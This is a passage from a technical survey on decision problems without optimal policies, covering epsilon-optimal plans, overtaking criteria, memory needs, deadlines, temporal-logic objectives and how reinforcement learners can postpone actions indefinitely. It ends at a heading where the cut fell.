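Casper also discusses an iterated form of the St. Petersburg gamble. In the basic gamble, the prize doubles with each flip of a coin until the first tails, so the expected prize is infinite, although every prize the agent can win is finite. In the iterated form, the agent may hand back its prize and play again as often as it likes. Before the first play, the plan "play once and keep the prize" has infinite expected value, and no plan can have more. But once the agent has seen its prize, however large, another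 play has a higher expected value, so an agent that reconsiders after each play hands back every prize it wins.

A ceiling on the winnings gives the tripling gamble an optimal policy. If the winnings can't exceed 1,000, an agent that has reached 729 should stop, because another flip has an expected value of only 500. At 243 it should still flip, for an expected 364.5. The optimal policy is to stop after six heads in a row, which has an expected value of about 11.4. The ceiling works because the winnings can reach it, whereas the rising button's payments never reach their ceiling.

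## What can be chosen when no policy is optimal?

### Coming within ε of the bound

An agent at the rising button cannot reach the bound, but it can get close. If a criterion gives each policy a number and the value V, the least upper bound of those numbers, is finite, then for every ε > 0 some policy comes within ε of V. Otherwise V − ε would be a smaller upper bound. With the rising button, pressing at step 7 comes within 0.01 of the value, step 10 within 0.001 and step 20 within a millionth. In the cake-eating problem, 99 equal slices come within 0.01.

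The criterion does not determine the tolerance ε. It ranks pressing at step 8 above pressing at step 7, so by that standard an agent that presses at step 7 is making a mistake. A smaller ε always allows a better policy, and there is no smallest positive number, so the choice of ε has no best answer, as in the naming game. The modeler needs a reason from outside the criterion, for example that nobody can measure the payments more finely than 0.01. The tolerance also depends on the unit of reward, unless it is a percentage of the value, as in Ornstein's theorem.

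An agent that picks a new ε-optimal plan at every step can still wait forever. At step 7, pressing immediately is within 0.01 of the value, but so is planning to press at step 8. The agent needs a further rule, such as to press as soon as doing so is within the tolerance.

With the unbounded button, the value is infinite, so stopping at any fixed date falls infinitely short of it. The agent could instead aim for a payment of at least N, but it would have to choose N without any bound on how much it is giving up. By contrast, an agent that stops at step 7 with the rising button knows that it loses less than 1% of what any policy could earn.

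Overtaking criteria compare policies in pairs, so a tolerance has to apply to one policy's lead over another. Suppose a policy is good enough if the lower limit of its lead over every rival is at least −ε. In the two-state process of spending and investing, always spending is good enough with ε = 0.25. In Denardo and Miller's example with c = 1, each of the two choices repeatedly falls 1 behind the other. Choosing by a fair coin is never more than 1/2 behind in expectation, and no policy is good enough with ε below 1/2. For the rising annuity, no ε is large enough, because the lead of a later start grows without limit.

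### Plans that no rival overtakes

Economists have instead tried weakening the definition of "optimal". Brock (1968), in *On Existence of Weakly Maximal Programs in Von Neumann Growth Models*, calls a plan weakly maximal if no other plan's cumulative utility eventually stays more than some fixed positive amount above its own.

His example is an economy with one good and one unit of labor per period. Labor can turn one unit of the good into two, which yields no utility, or turn two units into one, which yields a utility of 1. If the economy starts with 1.5 units and divides its labor equally, it ends each period with 1.5 units and a utility of 1/2. Another plan can reduce the stock to 1 in the first period, for a utility of 2/3, and then alternate between the two activities, for utilities of 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Its total utility is 1/6 above the steady plan's after odd periods and 1/3 below it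 after even ones. The steady plan is therefore not catching-up optimal, but it is weakly maximal.

Brock proves that such a plan exists when the golden rule is unique. He assigns prices to the goods and measures each plan's total loss relative to the golden rule at those prices. The plan with the smallest total loss is weakly maximal, because another plan could stay ahead of it only by always holding less valuable stocks. This cannot happen, because average stocks converge to the golden-rule level under any plan that does not fall behind the golden rule without limit. The difference between the two plans' stocks therefore averages out to zero.

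This argument fails when there are several golden rules, because the rival can settle at a different one. Brock notes that cake-eating has several, since an uneaten cake of any size is a steady state with the highest sustainable utility, which is zero. Every cake-eating plan is overtaken. The rising button, the unbounded button and the annuity have no weakly maximal policy either, because a policy that presses later always gains a lasting lead.

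Where weakly maximal plans exist, there may be too many of them. In Brock's example, no rival permanently overtakes either the steady plan or the alternating plan, although the alternating plan is behind the steady plan by 1/12 on average. Weak maximality therefore doesn't rank the steady plan above the alternating one, but average overtaking does.

### Sporadic overtaking

In their work on sporadic overtaking, Flesch and colleagues use a stricter test than Brock's. A policy passes if, against each rival, it is level or ahead at infinitely many horizons, so it fails if some rival is strictly ahead at every horizon from some point on, even if the lead shrinks to zero.

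They prove existence for finite processes with deterministic transitions by constructing a stationary policy that passes against every deterministic rival. For a given discount factor, all discount-optimal policies have the same total value, so the one with less value still to come has collected more. Their policy leads the agent to the state with the lowest remaining value among those the agent can keep returning to, then repeats a loop through that state. A discount-optimal rival must also keep returning to some state, where the remaining value is at least as high, so at infinitely many dates the rival has collected no more.

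The test can accept policies that are not Blackwell optimal. Suppose an agent can either do nothing or borrow 1 and repay it at the next step, as often as it likes. Constant borrowing has running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Doing nothing passes the test because its total is the same at every even date, although it is never higher. Only constant borrowing is Blackwell optimal. In a deterministic process, if the test compares discounted rewards instead, with γ close enough to 1, it selects exactly the Blackwell-optimal policies.

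With random transitions, there may be no policy that passes the sporadic test. In another example from Flesch and colleagues, the agent can borrow 1 only once and repays it at a random date. Its expected total at a late date is the probability that it has not yet repaid. At step 12 this is about 0.001 if the agent borrowed at step 1 and 0.002 if it borrowed at step 2. Borrowing one step later always doubles the expected total at late dates, but never borrowing leaves it at zero. Every policy is optimal under the catching-up criterion because the leads all shrink to zero. The problem arises only because the sporadic test counts arbitrarily small leads.

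Randomized policies cause the same failure even when transitions are deterministic. Suppose the agent can borrow once and must repay at the next step. Every deterministic policy ends with a total of 0. An agent that borrows with a small fixed probability at each step has a positive expected total at every date, because it may have just borrowed. At step 100, the expected total is about 0.000003 if that probability is 10%, and 0.0037 if it is 1%. Any smaller positive probability eventually gives a higher expected total, but a probability of zero always gives a total of 0.

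Comparing policies on individual runs rather than by expected totals can also fail to identify a best one. Flesch and colleagues show this with an agent that can repeatedly bet 1 on a fair coin. If the agent bets until it is ahead by n and then stops, it reaches n with probability 1, however large n is. An agent that aims for n + 1 therefore ends up ahead of one that aims for n in almost every run. No target is best, although the expected winnings at any fixed date are zero for all of them.

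### Randomizing the date

The expected payment from the unbounded button is infinite if the agent presses with probability 1/2 each time the payment has doubled, at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent is certain to press eventually, and no policy has a higher expected payment. But the agent gets only 2 in half of all runs and at most 4 in three quarters of them. Its chance of getting at least 1,000 is 1 in 512.

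Suppose the agent skips the first ten of these dates and then follows the same rule. Each possible payment is then 1,024 times as large, with the same probability as before. The two policies still rank equally by total reward, although anyone who prefers more to less would choose the second. Skipping another date always helps, but an agent that skips every date never presses. With randomization, the agent therefore faces the same problem in choosing a distribution over dates as it did in choosing a single date.

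For the rising button, an agent that randomizes has to wait much longer on average for a high payment than one that uses a clock. If it presses with probability p at every step, its expected payment is 1/(1 + p). An expected payment of 0.99 therefore requires p to be about 0.01, which makes the average wait 100 steps. An agent with a clock can get more than 0.99 by pressing at step 7.

### How much memory near-optimal play needs

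A near-optimal policy is of little use if the agent cannot carry it out. Mayr and Munday (2021), in *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives*, studied this problem for processes with countably many states. Their agent maximizes the probability that, on a single run, the lower limit of the individual rewards, their running total or their running average is at least zero.

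In one example, the agent plays an endless series of rounds. In each round, it receives i times a stake, where i is random and the stake is larger than everything the agent could have accumulated before. It then chooses a number j and gives up j times the stake. Every choice except the highest carries some risk of a trap in which the agent loses 1 per step forever, and the risk is greater for smaller j. The agent should always choose j = i. If it gives up more than it received, its average reward drops below −1, and if it gives up less, it takes an unnecessary risk of the trap.

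Under these probabilities, an agent that repeatedly confuses draws of 0 and 1 fails. In round n, chance draws 0 with probability 1/ln n, and paying back 0 has a trap risk of 1/(n ln n). An agent that pays back 0 only after receiving 0 therefore faces a trap risk of 1/(n(ln n)²) per round, and these risks have a finite sum. Chance draws 1 with probability 1/ln ln n, so paying back 0 after receiving 1 as well adds a risk of 1/(n ln n ln ln n) per round. These added risks have an infinite sum, so the agent is certain to fall into the trap eventually. If it pays back 1 in both cases, its average drops below −1 infinitely often.

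The range of numbers grows slowly from round to round. An agent with a fixed number of memory states must eventually confuse some of the numbers, and Mayr and Munday prove that its probability of success is 0, even if it randomizes. An agent with enough memory can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by skipping the early rounds and then always copying. A step counter does not help, because the state already reveals the step number. A record of the total reward helps, because it shows how much the agent has just received.

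When only expected rewards matter, an agent never needs to know more than the state and the step, by the theorem of Derman and Strauch, but here it does. An agent that draws j at random, with the same probabilities as chance but independently of i, has the same expected reward at every step of a round as one that copies i, at least until it reaches a trap. But it is certain to fail, because success depends on which rewards occur together in the same run.

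Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, extended these results and showed that they do not depend on large rewards. The same memory requirements hold when every reward is −1, 0 or 1 and no state has more than two successors, in the cases where the table assumes finitely many successors per state.

| What must have a nonnegative lower limit | Finitely many successors per state | Infinitely many successors allowed |
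|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | No memory | Step counter |
| Running total | Reward counter | Both counters |
| Running average | Both counters | Both counters |

The table applies to ε-optimal policies and to any optimal ones. For a related objective, that the upper limit of the individual rewards be nonnegative, ε-optimal policies can require more memory than optimal ones. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* shows that if an optimal policy exists for this objective, there is also a stationary randomized one, while an ε-optimal policy may need a step counter and one additional bit of memory.

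The tolerance ε can determine how much the agent has to remember. In *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025), the agent aims for a high expected average but must meet a minimum standard on every run. Under one ε-optimal policy, the agent pursues the high average until it reaches a suitable state or N steps have passed, then switches to a policy that guarantees the standard. A smaller ε can require a larger N, so the agent may have to count more steps.

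An opponent can make memory necessary even when there are finitely many states. In the Big Match, a two-player game that one player can end with one irrevocable move, no policy that uses only the state and the step number is near-optimal for the long-run average. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025), the number of memory states in early near-optimal strategies grew in proportion to the number of steps. Later work reduced this to a fixed number for the Big Match, if the player also knows the step number.

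### Setting a deadline

With a deadline at step D, the problem has a finite horizon, and an optimal policy exists for each of the four buttons. The agent should press the rising or the unbounded button at step D. It should start the annuity at step 3 if D = 10, at step 6 if D = 100 and at step 9 if D = 1,000. Discounting with mean lifetimes of 10, 100 and 1,000 gives the same starting steps. But if the process continues past step D, a later deadline always allows a better policy, so the agent again has to choose a number.

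*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out the AIXI model, contains an example in which letting the agent's lifetime tend to infinity gives the worst possible result. An agent that works for s consecutive days can then take s² days of holiday. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1, and work gives no reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent should work for 10 days and then rest for 100. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it should work for 100 days first. As the lifetime grows, the agent starts its holiday later and later, and in the limit it works forever and receives no reward.

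The problem has good infinite plans, so this failure comes from taking the limit of the finite ones. Repeatedly working for 2 days and then resting for 4 gives an average of 2/3. If the agent works 1 day and rests 1, works 2 and rests 4, works 3 and rests 9, and so on, its average tends to 1, so this policy is optimal under the long-run average.

A deadline also has to stay fixed. An agent that always plans for the next 100 steps never presses the rising button, just as Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which counted only the current and next rewards, never collected. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers a horizon proportional to the agent's age, and remarks that people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. A sharp cutoff at such a horizon also leads to endless delay, because the end of the planning period recedes even faster. Hutter's smoothly declining weights, 1/(k(k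 + 1)) for step k, avoid this delay, but they make the agent press the unbounded button at step 1, for a payment of 1.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* leaves open whether the choice of lifetime matters much once it is large enough. It hardly matters for the annuity, where raising the lifetime from 1,000 steps to a million moves the best start only from step 9 to step 19. It matters much more for the unbounded button, where the same change raises the payment from 1,000 to a million.

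## Can an instruction to do something eventually be postponed forever?

A deadline, a tolerance and a discount factor are numbers the modeler has to supply. Ordinary instructions often contain no such number, as in "deliver the parcel eventually" or "keep coming back to check the boiler". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such instructions. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, and researchers now also use it to set tasks for learning agents. An LTL formula is either true or false of an infinite run, and the agent tries to maximize the probability that it is true. In a process with finitely many states and actions, some policy always achieves the maximum. But an agent told to do something "eventually" has no reason to do it at any particular step.

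### Eventually, always and infinitely often

LTL starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the parcel is at the door". F p ("eventually p") is true if p holds now or at some later step. G p ("always p") is true if p holds now and at every later step. Nesting the two gives G F p, which means p holds infinitely often, and F G p, which means p holds forever from some step on. LTL also has operators for "next" and "until".

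*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses this notation for three standard test problems for learning agents. Getting a car up a hill is F goal, keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G up, and swinging a pendulum up and then holding it there is F G up.

| Formula | Can a finite record prove it true? | Can a finite record prove it false? |
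|---|---|---|
| F p (eventually) | Yes | No |
| G p (always) | No | Yes |
| G F p (infinitely often) | No | No |
| F G p (forever from some step on) | No | No |
| p within 100 steps | Yes | Yes |

G p is a safety property, which means that every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. F p is a liveness property, which means that every finite beginning has some continuation that makes it true. Leslie Lamport introduced these terms in the 1970s, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined liveness in 1985. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) state both definitions in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

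No finite record can show that an agent has violated a liveness goal, because the agent could still comply later. An agent that is told to press a button eventually and waits forever does violate the instruction, but the violation does not happen at any particular step.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. "Stay on the road until you reach the station" forbids leaving the road too early (safety) and requires reaching the station (liveness). A driver who circles the block forever never breaks the safety part, and nobody can show at any point that the driver has broken the liveness part.

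### From a formula to a policy

For F p, the agent only has to reach a state where p holds. Other formulas depend on what has already happened, so the state must include some record of the past. The standard method keeps this record in an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run one step at a time. Some of its transitions are accepting. In the most common design, a Büchi automaton, a run satisfies the formula if the automaton can take accepting transitions infinitely often.

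Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, use the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Their automaton has three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. A run succeeds if the automaton reaches the one-visit state and stays there.

The next step is to run the automaton alongside the MDP. Each state of the resulting "product" pairs a state of the system with a state of the automaton. The agent can stay in some sets of these pairs forever and keep taking accepting transitions. Once it enters such a set, it can satisfy the formula with probability 1, so it only has to maximize the probability of reaching one. For some formulas, the automaton has to guess when the run has entered its final phase. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that extra actions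 can represent these guesses, so that the agent makes them.

In a finite MDP, some deterministic stationary policy attains the highest probability of reaching a target, as Baier, Hermanns and Katoen note in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*. So in the product MDP, the agent needs to remember only the automaton's state.

An optimal policy therefore exists, but there are usually many, and they can differ in how long they delay. The car in the example can drive for any finite number of steps before its one visit to the petrol station and still succeed with probability 1. It fails only if it never stops there. The fixed button has the same structure under total reward, where each wait is conserving but waiting forever is not equalizing.

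The same tie appears when a program computes the best probabilities. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe a product with one state and two actions. Both actions lead back to that state, but only one of the transitions is accepting. Both have value 1 because the agent can always take the accepting one later, so the agent cannot choose between them by value. Their software picks at random among all actions with the highest value. In a finite process, this random choice is enough to reach a target with the best possible probability. From any state with a positive value, some sequence of these actions leads to the target, and an agent that keeps mixing them cannot avoid that sequence forever.

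### When delay pays

The indifference matters once the agent also has a reason to wait. Suppose a machine earns 1 for each step in state A, where it produces, and 0 for each step in state B, where it is maintained. It starts in A and can switch or stay at every step. Its instruction is to visit B infinitely often, and the goal is to maximize reward among the policies that obey.

Under discounting with γ = 0.9, staying in A forever would be worth 10, but it breaks the instruction. Visiting B every 10 steps gives 9.405, every 50 steps 9.994, and every 100 steps 9.99997. A visit at step t reduces the total by γ^(t−1), so postponing all visits by one step multiplies the total loss by γ. Every schedule that follows the instruction can be improved this way, so none is optimal, whatever the discount factor.

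Discounting gave the rising button a best date because it makes the reward vary continuously with the policy. The reward is continuous here too, but schedules that visit B later and later converge to "stay in A forever", which is not permitted, just as 1 is not permitted in the naming game. An agent that replans at every step therefore never goes to B.

Under the long-run average, an optimal policy does exist. If the machine visits B at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it has made 9 visits by step 1,000 and 19 by step 1,000,000. Its average reward tends to 1, the highest possible value, and it still visits B infinitely often. Any other schedule with ever longer gaps between visits does equally well, because the average depends only on the share of time spent in B, and that share tends to zero.

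This policy needs a clock or a counter that can grow without limit. Kazemi and colleagues show, in a version where switching states also earns nothing, that no finite-memory policy is optimal. A finite-memory policy turns the process into a finite Markov chain, so if it visits B infinitely often, it spends some positive share f of its time there and its average is at most 1 − f. It can still come within any ε > 0 of the maximum by visiting B at a fixed, long enough interval.

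Again, no policy is best under the criteria that compare accumulated reward without discounting. Under the catching-up criterion, an agent that skips every second visit to B in a given schedule still visits B infinitely often, and its lead in accumulated reward over the original schedule grows without bound.

This conflict arises in mean-payoff parity games, which computer scientists use to design controllers automatically. One player wants a high long-run average payoff but must also satisfy a condition on which states recur infinitely often. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) describes a strategy that repeats a high-payoff cycle for longer and longer before each detour to satisfy the condition. It also proves that if some finite-memory strategy is optimal, then some memoryless strategy is too. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments*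 (2010) gives the corresponding result for MDPs, with deterministic strategies.

By that result, no deterministic policy with finite memory is optimal for the machine, because no deterministic stationary policy is. From A, a deterministic stationary policy can stay in A, which breaks the instruction, alternate between A and B for an average of 1/2, or move to B and stay there for an average of 0. Only the player with the double task needs unlimited memory, since *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) shows that the opponent needs no memory at all.

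Kazemi and colleagues also give a method for learning nearly optimal behavior in such cases. At each step, an alarm goes off with a small probability β. After that, every step earns less than the worst ordinary reward until the agent meets its obligation. With β = 0.01, the machine would go to B about once every 100 steps. A smaller β brings the average closer to 1. The method can also convert the learned policy into an optimal policy that uses unlimited memory.

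### Turning a formula into rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and must learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Most learning algorithms take numerical rewards as input, so researchers have tried to translate formulas into rewards.

The obvious way to translate the formula into rewards is to give 1 for every accepting transition. Hahn and colleagues point out that this rewards frequency, which doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfied. One policy might guarantee an accepting transition every ten steps, while another has a 1/2 probability of producing one at every step and otherwise never produces any. The first is certain to satisfy the formula but averages a reward of 0.1 per step, while the second averages 0.5 despite satisfying the formula with probability only 1/2.

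Their own translation adds a final state with no exit. Each accepting transition leads there with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent maximizes its probability of reaching that state. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, while a run with k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζ^k. For 20 accepting transitions, this is 18% at ζ = 0.99 and 0.2% at ζ = 0.9999. For any fixed k, this probability approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1. Steps without an accepting transition cannot end the run, so this method, unlike ordinary discounting, does not penalize delay.

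Hahn and colleagues proved that for every ζ above some threshold, a policy that maximizes the probability of arriving also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. They tested the effect of ζ on a process with two long chains of states. One chain consists of accepting transitions but leads to failure, while the other has none on the way but leads to success. After 20,000 training runs of 80 steps each, the learner rated the two chains as equally good when ζ was low, so its policy succeeded half the time. At higher values of ζ, it always chose the chain that leads to success.

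The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call this the method's main drawback, because nobody can choose ζ correctly in advance. They also proved that no translation of "eventually reach the goal" into discounted rewards works for all transition probabilities, even if the rewards depend on the whole history.

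In a numerical example, a fast action reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. A slow action succeeds with probability 0.001 at every step, so it is certain to succeed eventually. If the goal pays 1 and γ = 0.99, the fast action is worth 0.9 and the slow one only about 0.09. The slow action becomes better at γ above about 0.99989, but a still slower action would be worth less than the fast one even at that discount factor. The general proof uses the same idea. Under any discounted reward scheme, reaching the goal at once must be worth more than never reaching it, by some margin. One can then make the slow route so slow that, after discounting, it is worth almost the same as never arriving.

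With the long-run average, "eventually" is easy to translate into rewards. The agent receives 1 per step from the moment it first reaches the goal, so its expected average equals the probability that it ever gets there. "p holds infinitely often", written G F p, is harder to translate. Alur and colleagues consider reward machines, which are automata that give rewards according to their internal state. They proved that no reward machine whose only input is whether p holds at each step can translate G F p for every MDP. A machine with finitely many states will give too little reward when p occurs rarely but infinitely often, and the agent will prefer a risky option under which p occurs more frequently.

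Le and colleagues solved this problem in 2024 with reward machines that also take the MDP's states and actions as input. They first show that some memory is necessary. With any rewards that depend only on the current transition, driving around forever has the same average reward whether or not the car first visits the petrol station once.

Their machine keeps a list of the transitions the agent has seen. It searches this list for small loops that satisfy the formula and assigns one action to each state of a loop. The agent earns 1 per step while it follows the assigned actions and 0 if it deviates, until it discovers a new transition. It therefore earns the same for a loop that reaches the required state every 1,000 steps as for one that does so every second step. Le and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest average reward under this scheme also has the highest probability of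 satisfying the formula. However, the machine can have exponentially many states.

This translation rules out waiting forever, but like any use of the long-run average it leaves the agent indifferent to a finite delay.

### What an agent can learn in finite time

Le and colleagues also proved that an agent can learn in the limit an optimal policy for any LTL formula. In each round k, their algorithm solves a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, and its accuracy grows over the rounds. With probability 1, every policy it produces from some round on is optimal, but the agent has no general way of knowing when it has reached that round.

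Yang and colleagues showed that a finite-time guarantee is impossible for most formulas. Such a guarantee requires an algorithm that, after a number of samples known in advance, finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every MDP of a given size. This algorithm exists only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true.

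Yang and colleagues' argument uses two MDPs with the same two actions. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p at each attempt, and action 2 leads to a dead end with the same probability. In the second, the actions are swapped. When p is small, most attempts have no effect, and until one does, the agent can only guess which action is right. To be correct with probability 90%, it needs at least 1,609 samples if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because the agent does not know p, no fixed number of samples is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on this example and another, the number of samples required rose as the informative transitions became rarer.

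Safety properties have the same problem. Alur and colleagues give an example in which one action seems to keep the system safe forever. If the action has even a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step, an agent that keeps using it is certain to fail eventually. A tiny error in an estimated transition probability can therefore make the estimated probability of success 1 when the true probability is 0. Discounted values change only slightly under such an error, which is why learning guarantees exist for them.

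Since 2025, researchers have tried to improve on learning in the limit. Kazemi and colleagues study agents that learn during a single endless run, without being returned to the starting state. Their method covers "absolute liveness" properties. A run that satisfies such a property still does so after any finite beginning is added to it. The agent may reset its automaton at any time for a penalty, so a bad start never traps it. If the penalty is large enough and the agent can get from every state of the MDP to every other, a standard algorithm for average rewards learns an optimal policy. How large the penalty must be again depends on unknown probabilities.

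The guarantee applies to policies that are stationary on the product. Suppose the formula is F G p, which requires the agent to eventually settle in a state where p holds. An agent that stays there for one step before resetting, then for two steps, then three, and so on, incurs the penalty less and less often. Kazemi and colleagues point out that its average is as high as that of an agent that settles, but it can fail the formula.

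*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) focuses on "eventually reach the goal", because a learning guarantee for this task carries over to every LTL formula. It criticizes the method of increasing discount factors because the factors are unrelated to the structure of the MDP and so give no insight into when the policy becomes optimal. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies processes without end components, which are sets of states where an agent can stay forever. Because the agent can't stay anywhere forever in these processes, the Bellman equation doesn't have the spurious solutions that it had for the fixed button.

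### Promptness, expiry and deadlines

One remedy is to change what "eventually" means. In 2007 Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi proposed prompt temporal logic, in which a condition marked with a prompt "eventually" must come true within k steps, for some bound k. The same k applies throughout the run, but the formula does not have to specify it. For the machine, this means the gaps between visits to B cannot grow without limit.

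Promptness rules out the schedule 2, 4, 8, 16, …, which was optimal under the long-run average, but leaves no optimal schedule to replace it. A machine that visits B every k steps averages 1 − 1/k, and a larger k is always allowed and gives a higher average. Requiring only that some bound exists is enough for someone checking a finished design, but it doesn't help an agent that gains by making the bound larger.

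| Instruction for state B | Best policy under discounting | Best policy under the long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely often | None | Ever longer gaps, average 1 |
| Promptly, with an unnamed bound | None | None |
| At least once in every k steps | Every k-th step | Every k-th step, average 1 − 1/k |

Setting an explicit bound restores an optimal policy. "At least once in every 100 steps" is a safety property, so a finite record can show that the machine has broken it. The machine still waits as long as the bound allows, but it now has to go at step 100.

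Fixed bounds work less well when outcomes are random. Suppose the machine must return to A after every step in B, and each attempt to enter B fails with probability 0.1. Even a machine that always tries will eventually fail 100 times in a row, though such runs are extremely rare. Every policy therefore has probability 0 of keeping all its gaps within 100 steps forever, and the formula no longer distinguishes a machine that always tries from one that never does. The instruction would have to cover a limited period or allow occasional failures.

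In 2017, Michael Littman and colleagues proposed a variant that discounts the logic itself. An obligation expires with some small probability at each step, much as the process itself does when γ is a chance of survival. An agent that has to press the fixed button then presses it at once. But the agent may again prefer a fast action to a slower one that is more likely to succeed. If the obligation survives each step with probability 0.99, the agent prefers a 90% chance of success now to certain success in about 1,000 steps. To get prompt action, the person who gives the instruction must accept a lower probability that it is ever carried out. If the agent also earns ordinary rewards, someone has to decide how much reward a given chance of success is worth.

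An explicit deadline for the whole task makes the formula finitary, and Yang and colleagues show that agents can learn such tasks with guarantees in finite time. The optimal policy may then depend on how much time is left. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a scheduler has to count steps to maximize the probability of finishing all its jobs within 10,000 steps.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a version of LTL for finite runs and rewards the agents only at the end, according to whether their formulas were satisfied. Discounting does not change the ranking of policies if every run has the same length, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. If a run can end early, discounting favors policies that finish sooner.

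### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the agent may be unable to achieve the best probability of visiting a goal infinitely often, and even coming close can require careful timing. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) discusses an example in which the agent keeps returning to a central state and picks a number i each time. It then visits the goal on its way back with probability 2^(−i) and falls into a trap with probability 3^(−i).

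A larger i means less risk for each visit to the goal, but also fewer visits. An agent that keeps using the same number is certain to fall into the trap. If it picks 1, 2, 3, … in turn, the risks soon become negligible, but it visits the goal only once on average. It has to increase i more slowly, for example by picking each i exactly 2^i times before moving on. It then makes about one visit on average in each block of 2^i picks, with a total risk of about (2/3)^i per block. If it starts at i = 10, it visits the goal infinitely often with a probability of about 95%.

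This agent chooses its action from the step number. In 1979 the mathematician Theodore Hill asked whether an agent can always play nearly optimally using only the state and the step number. He had already proved that it can if it has a choice in only finitely many states. Kiefer and colleagues showed that the general answer is no. They gave a process in which every policy that uses only the state and the step number succeeds with probability 0, although other policies succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

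The process is an endless chain of trees. In each tree, the agent repeatedly chooses between going down towards a goal state, which risks permanent failure, and going up, which avoids the risk. The successful policy goes down until it has visited one goal state in the current tree, then goes up for the rest of that tree. It must remember one bit, whether it has already visited a goal state in that tree, and a clock does not provide this information. Without the bit, a policy that goes down often enough to visit infinitely many goal states takes so many risks that it is certain to fail.

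The table shows which kinds of memory allow nearly optimal play when the objective is to visit a goal infinitely often. Kiefer and colleagues proved that a clock and one bit are enough in every process with countably many states. In an acyclic process, the agent can never return to a state it has left.

| Process | State only | One bit | Clock | Clock and one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
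| Choices in finitely many states | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acyclic | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any countable process | No | No | No | Yes |

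## Do reinforcement learners put things off in practice?

Engineers usually train reinforcement learners to maximize a discounted return, often over runs that stop after a fixed number of steps. A learner with accurate value estimates presses the fixed-reward button at once if the discount factor γ is below 1, but may never press it if γ = 1. The clearest cases of endless delay come from worked examples and small simulations, not from large trained systems, and discounting causes the delay in some of them.

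### Settings that act as a criterion

A learner's objective depends on γ, the step limit, and how its updates treat a run that reaches that limit. A typical learner estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. When a run times out, the programmer can set that last term to zero, as if the process had ended, which gives the learner a deadline. Keeping the term treats the timeout as an interruption and leaves the learner with the infinite-horizon discounted criterion.

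Suppose the unbounded button is used with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 50 steps. If a time-out counts as the end of the episode, the best policy is to press at step 50. If it counts as an interruption, it is still best to press at step 99 or 100. But the learner never gets past step 50 in training, so it has no experience with which to correct its guess about step 51.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, removed the time limits from standard robot simulations and Atari games. Some events, such as a robot's fall, still sent the agent back to the start with a penalty, but the rewards after the restart now counted too. On these modified tasks, agents trained without time limits did better than agents trained on the original versions, choosing actions that brought more reward but also more frequent restarts.

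### A greedy learner at the fixed button

Q-learning is a standard algorithm of this kind. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, study a version for deterministic tasks in which each new estimate simply replaces the old one. With rewards instead of costs, the rule is

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′.

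Suppose γ = 1 and all estimates start at zero. The learner tries the fixed button once and sets Q(press) to 1. In the next run it waits, and sets Q(wait) to 1 as well, because it could still press later. A greedy learner takes an action with the highest estimate, and here two actions tie. As Georgiev and colleagues note, it then takes whichever action comes first in its program. If that is "wait", the learner waits forever, and each wait leaves the estimate at 1.

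If Q(wait) starts at 5, the learner strictly prefers waiting, and the estimate stays at 5, as it did under value iteration.

At γ = 0.9, the estimate starts at 5 and each wait multiplies it by 0.9. After 16 waits it is about 0.93, which is below the value of pressing, so the learner presses. At γ = 1, random exploration also ends the delay, because the learner eventually presses by accident. These accidental presses stop if the operator turns exploration off after training.

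### When discounting causes the delay

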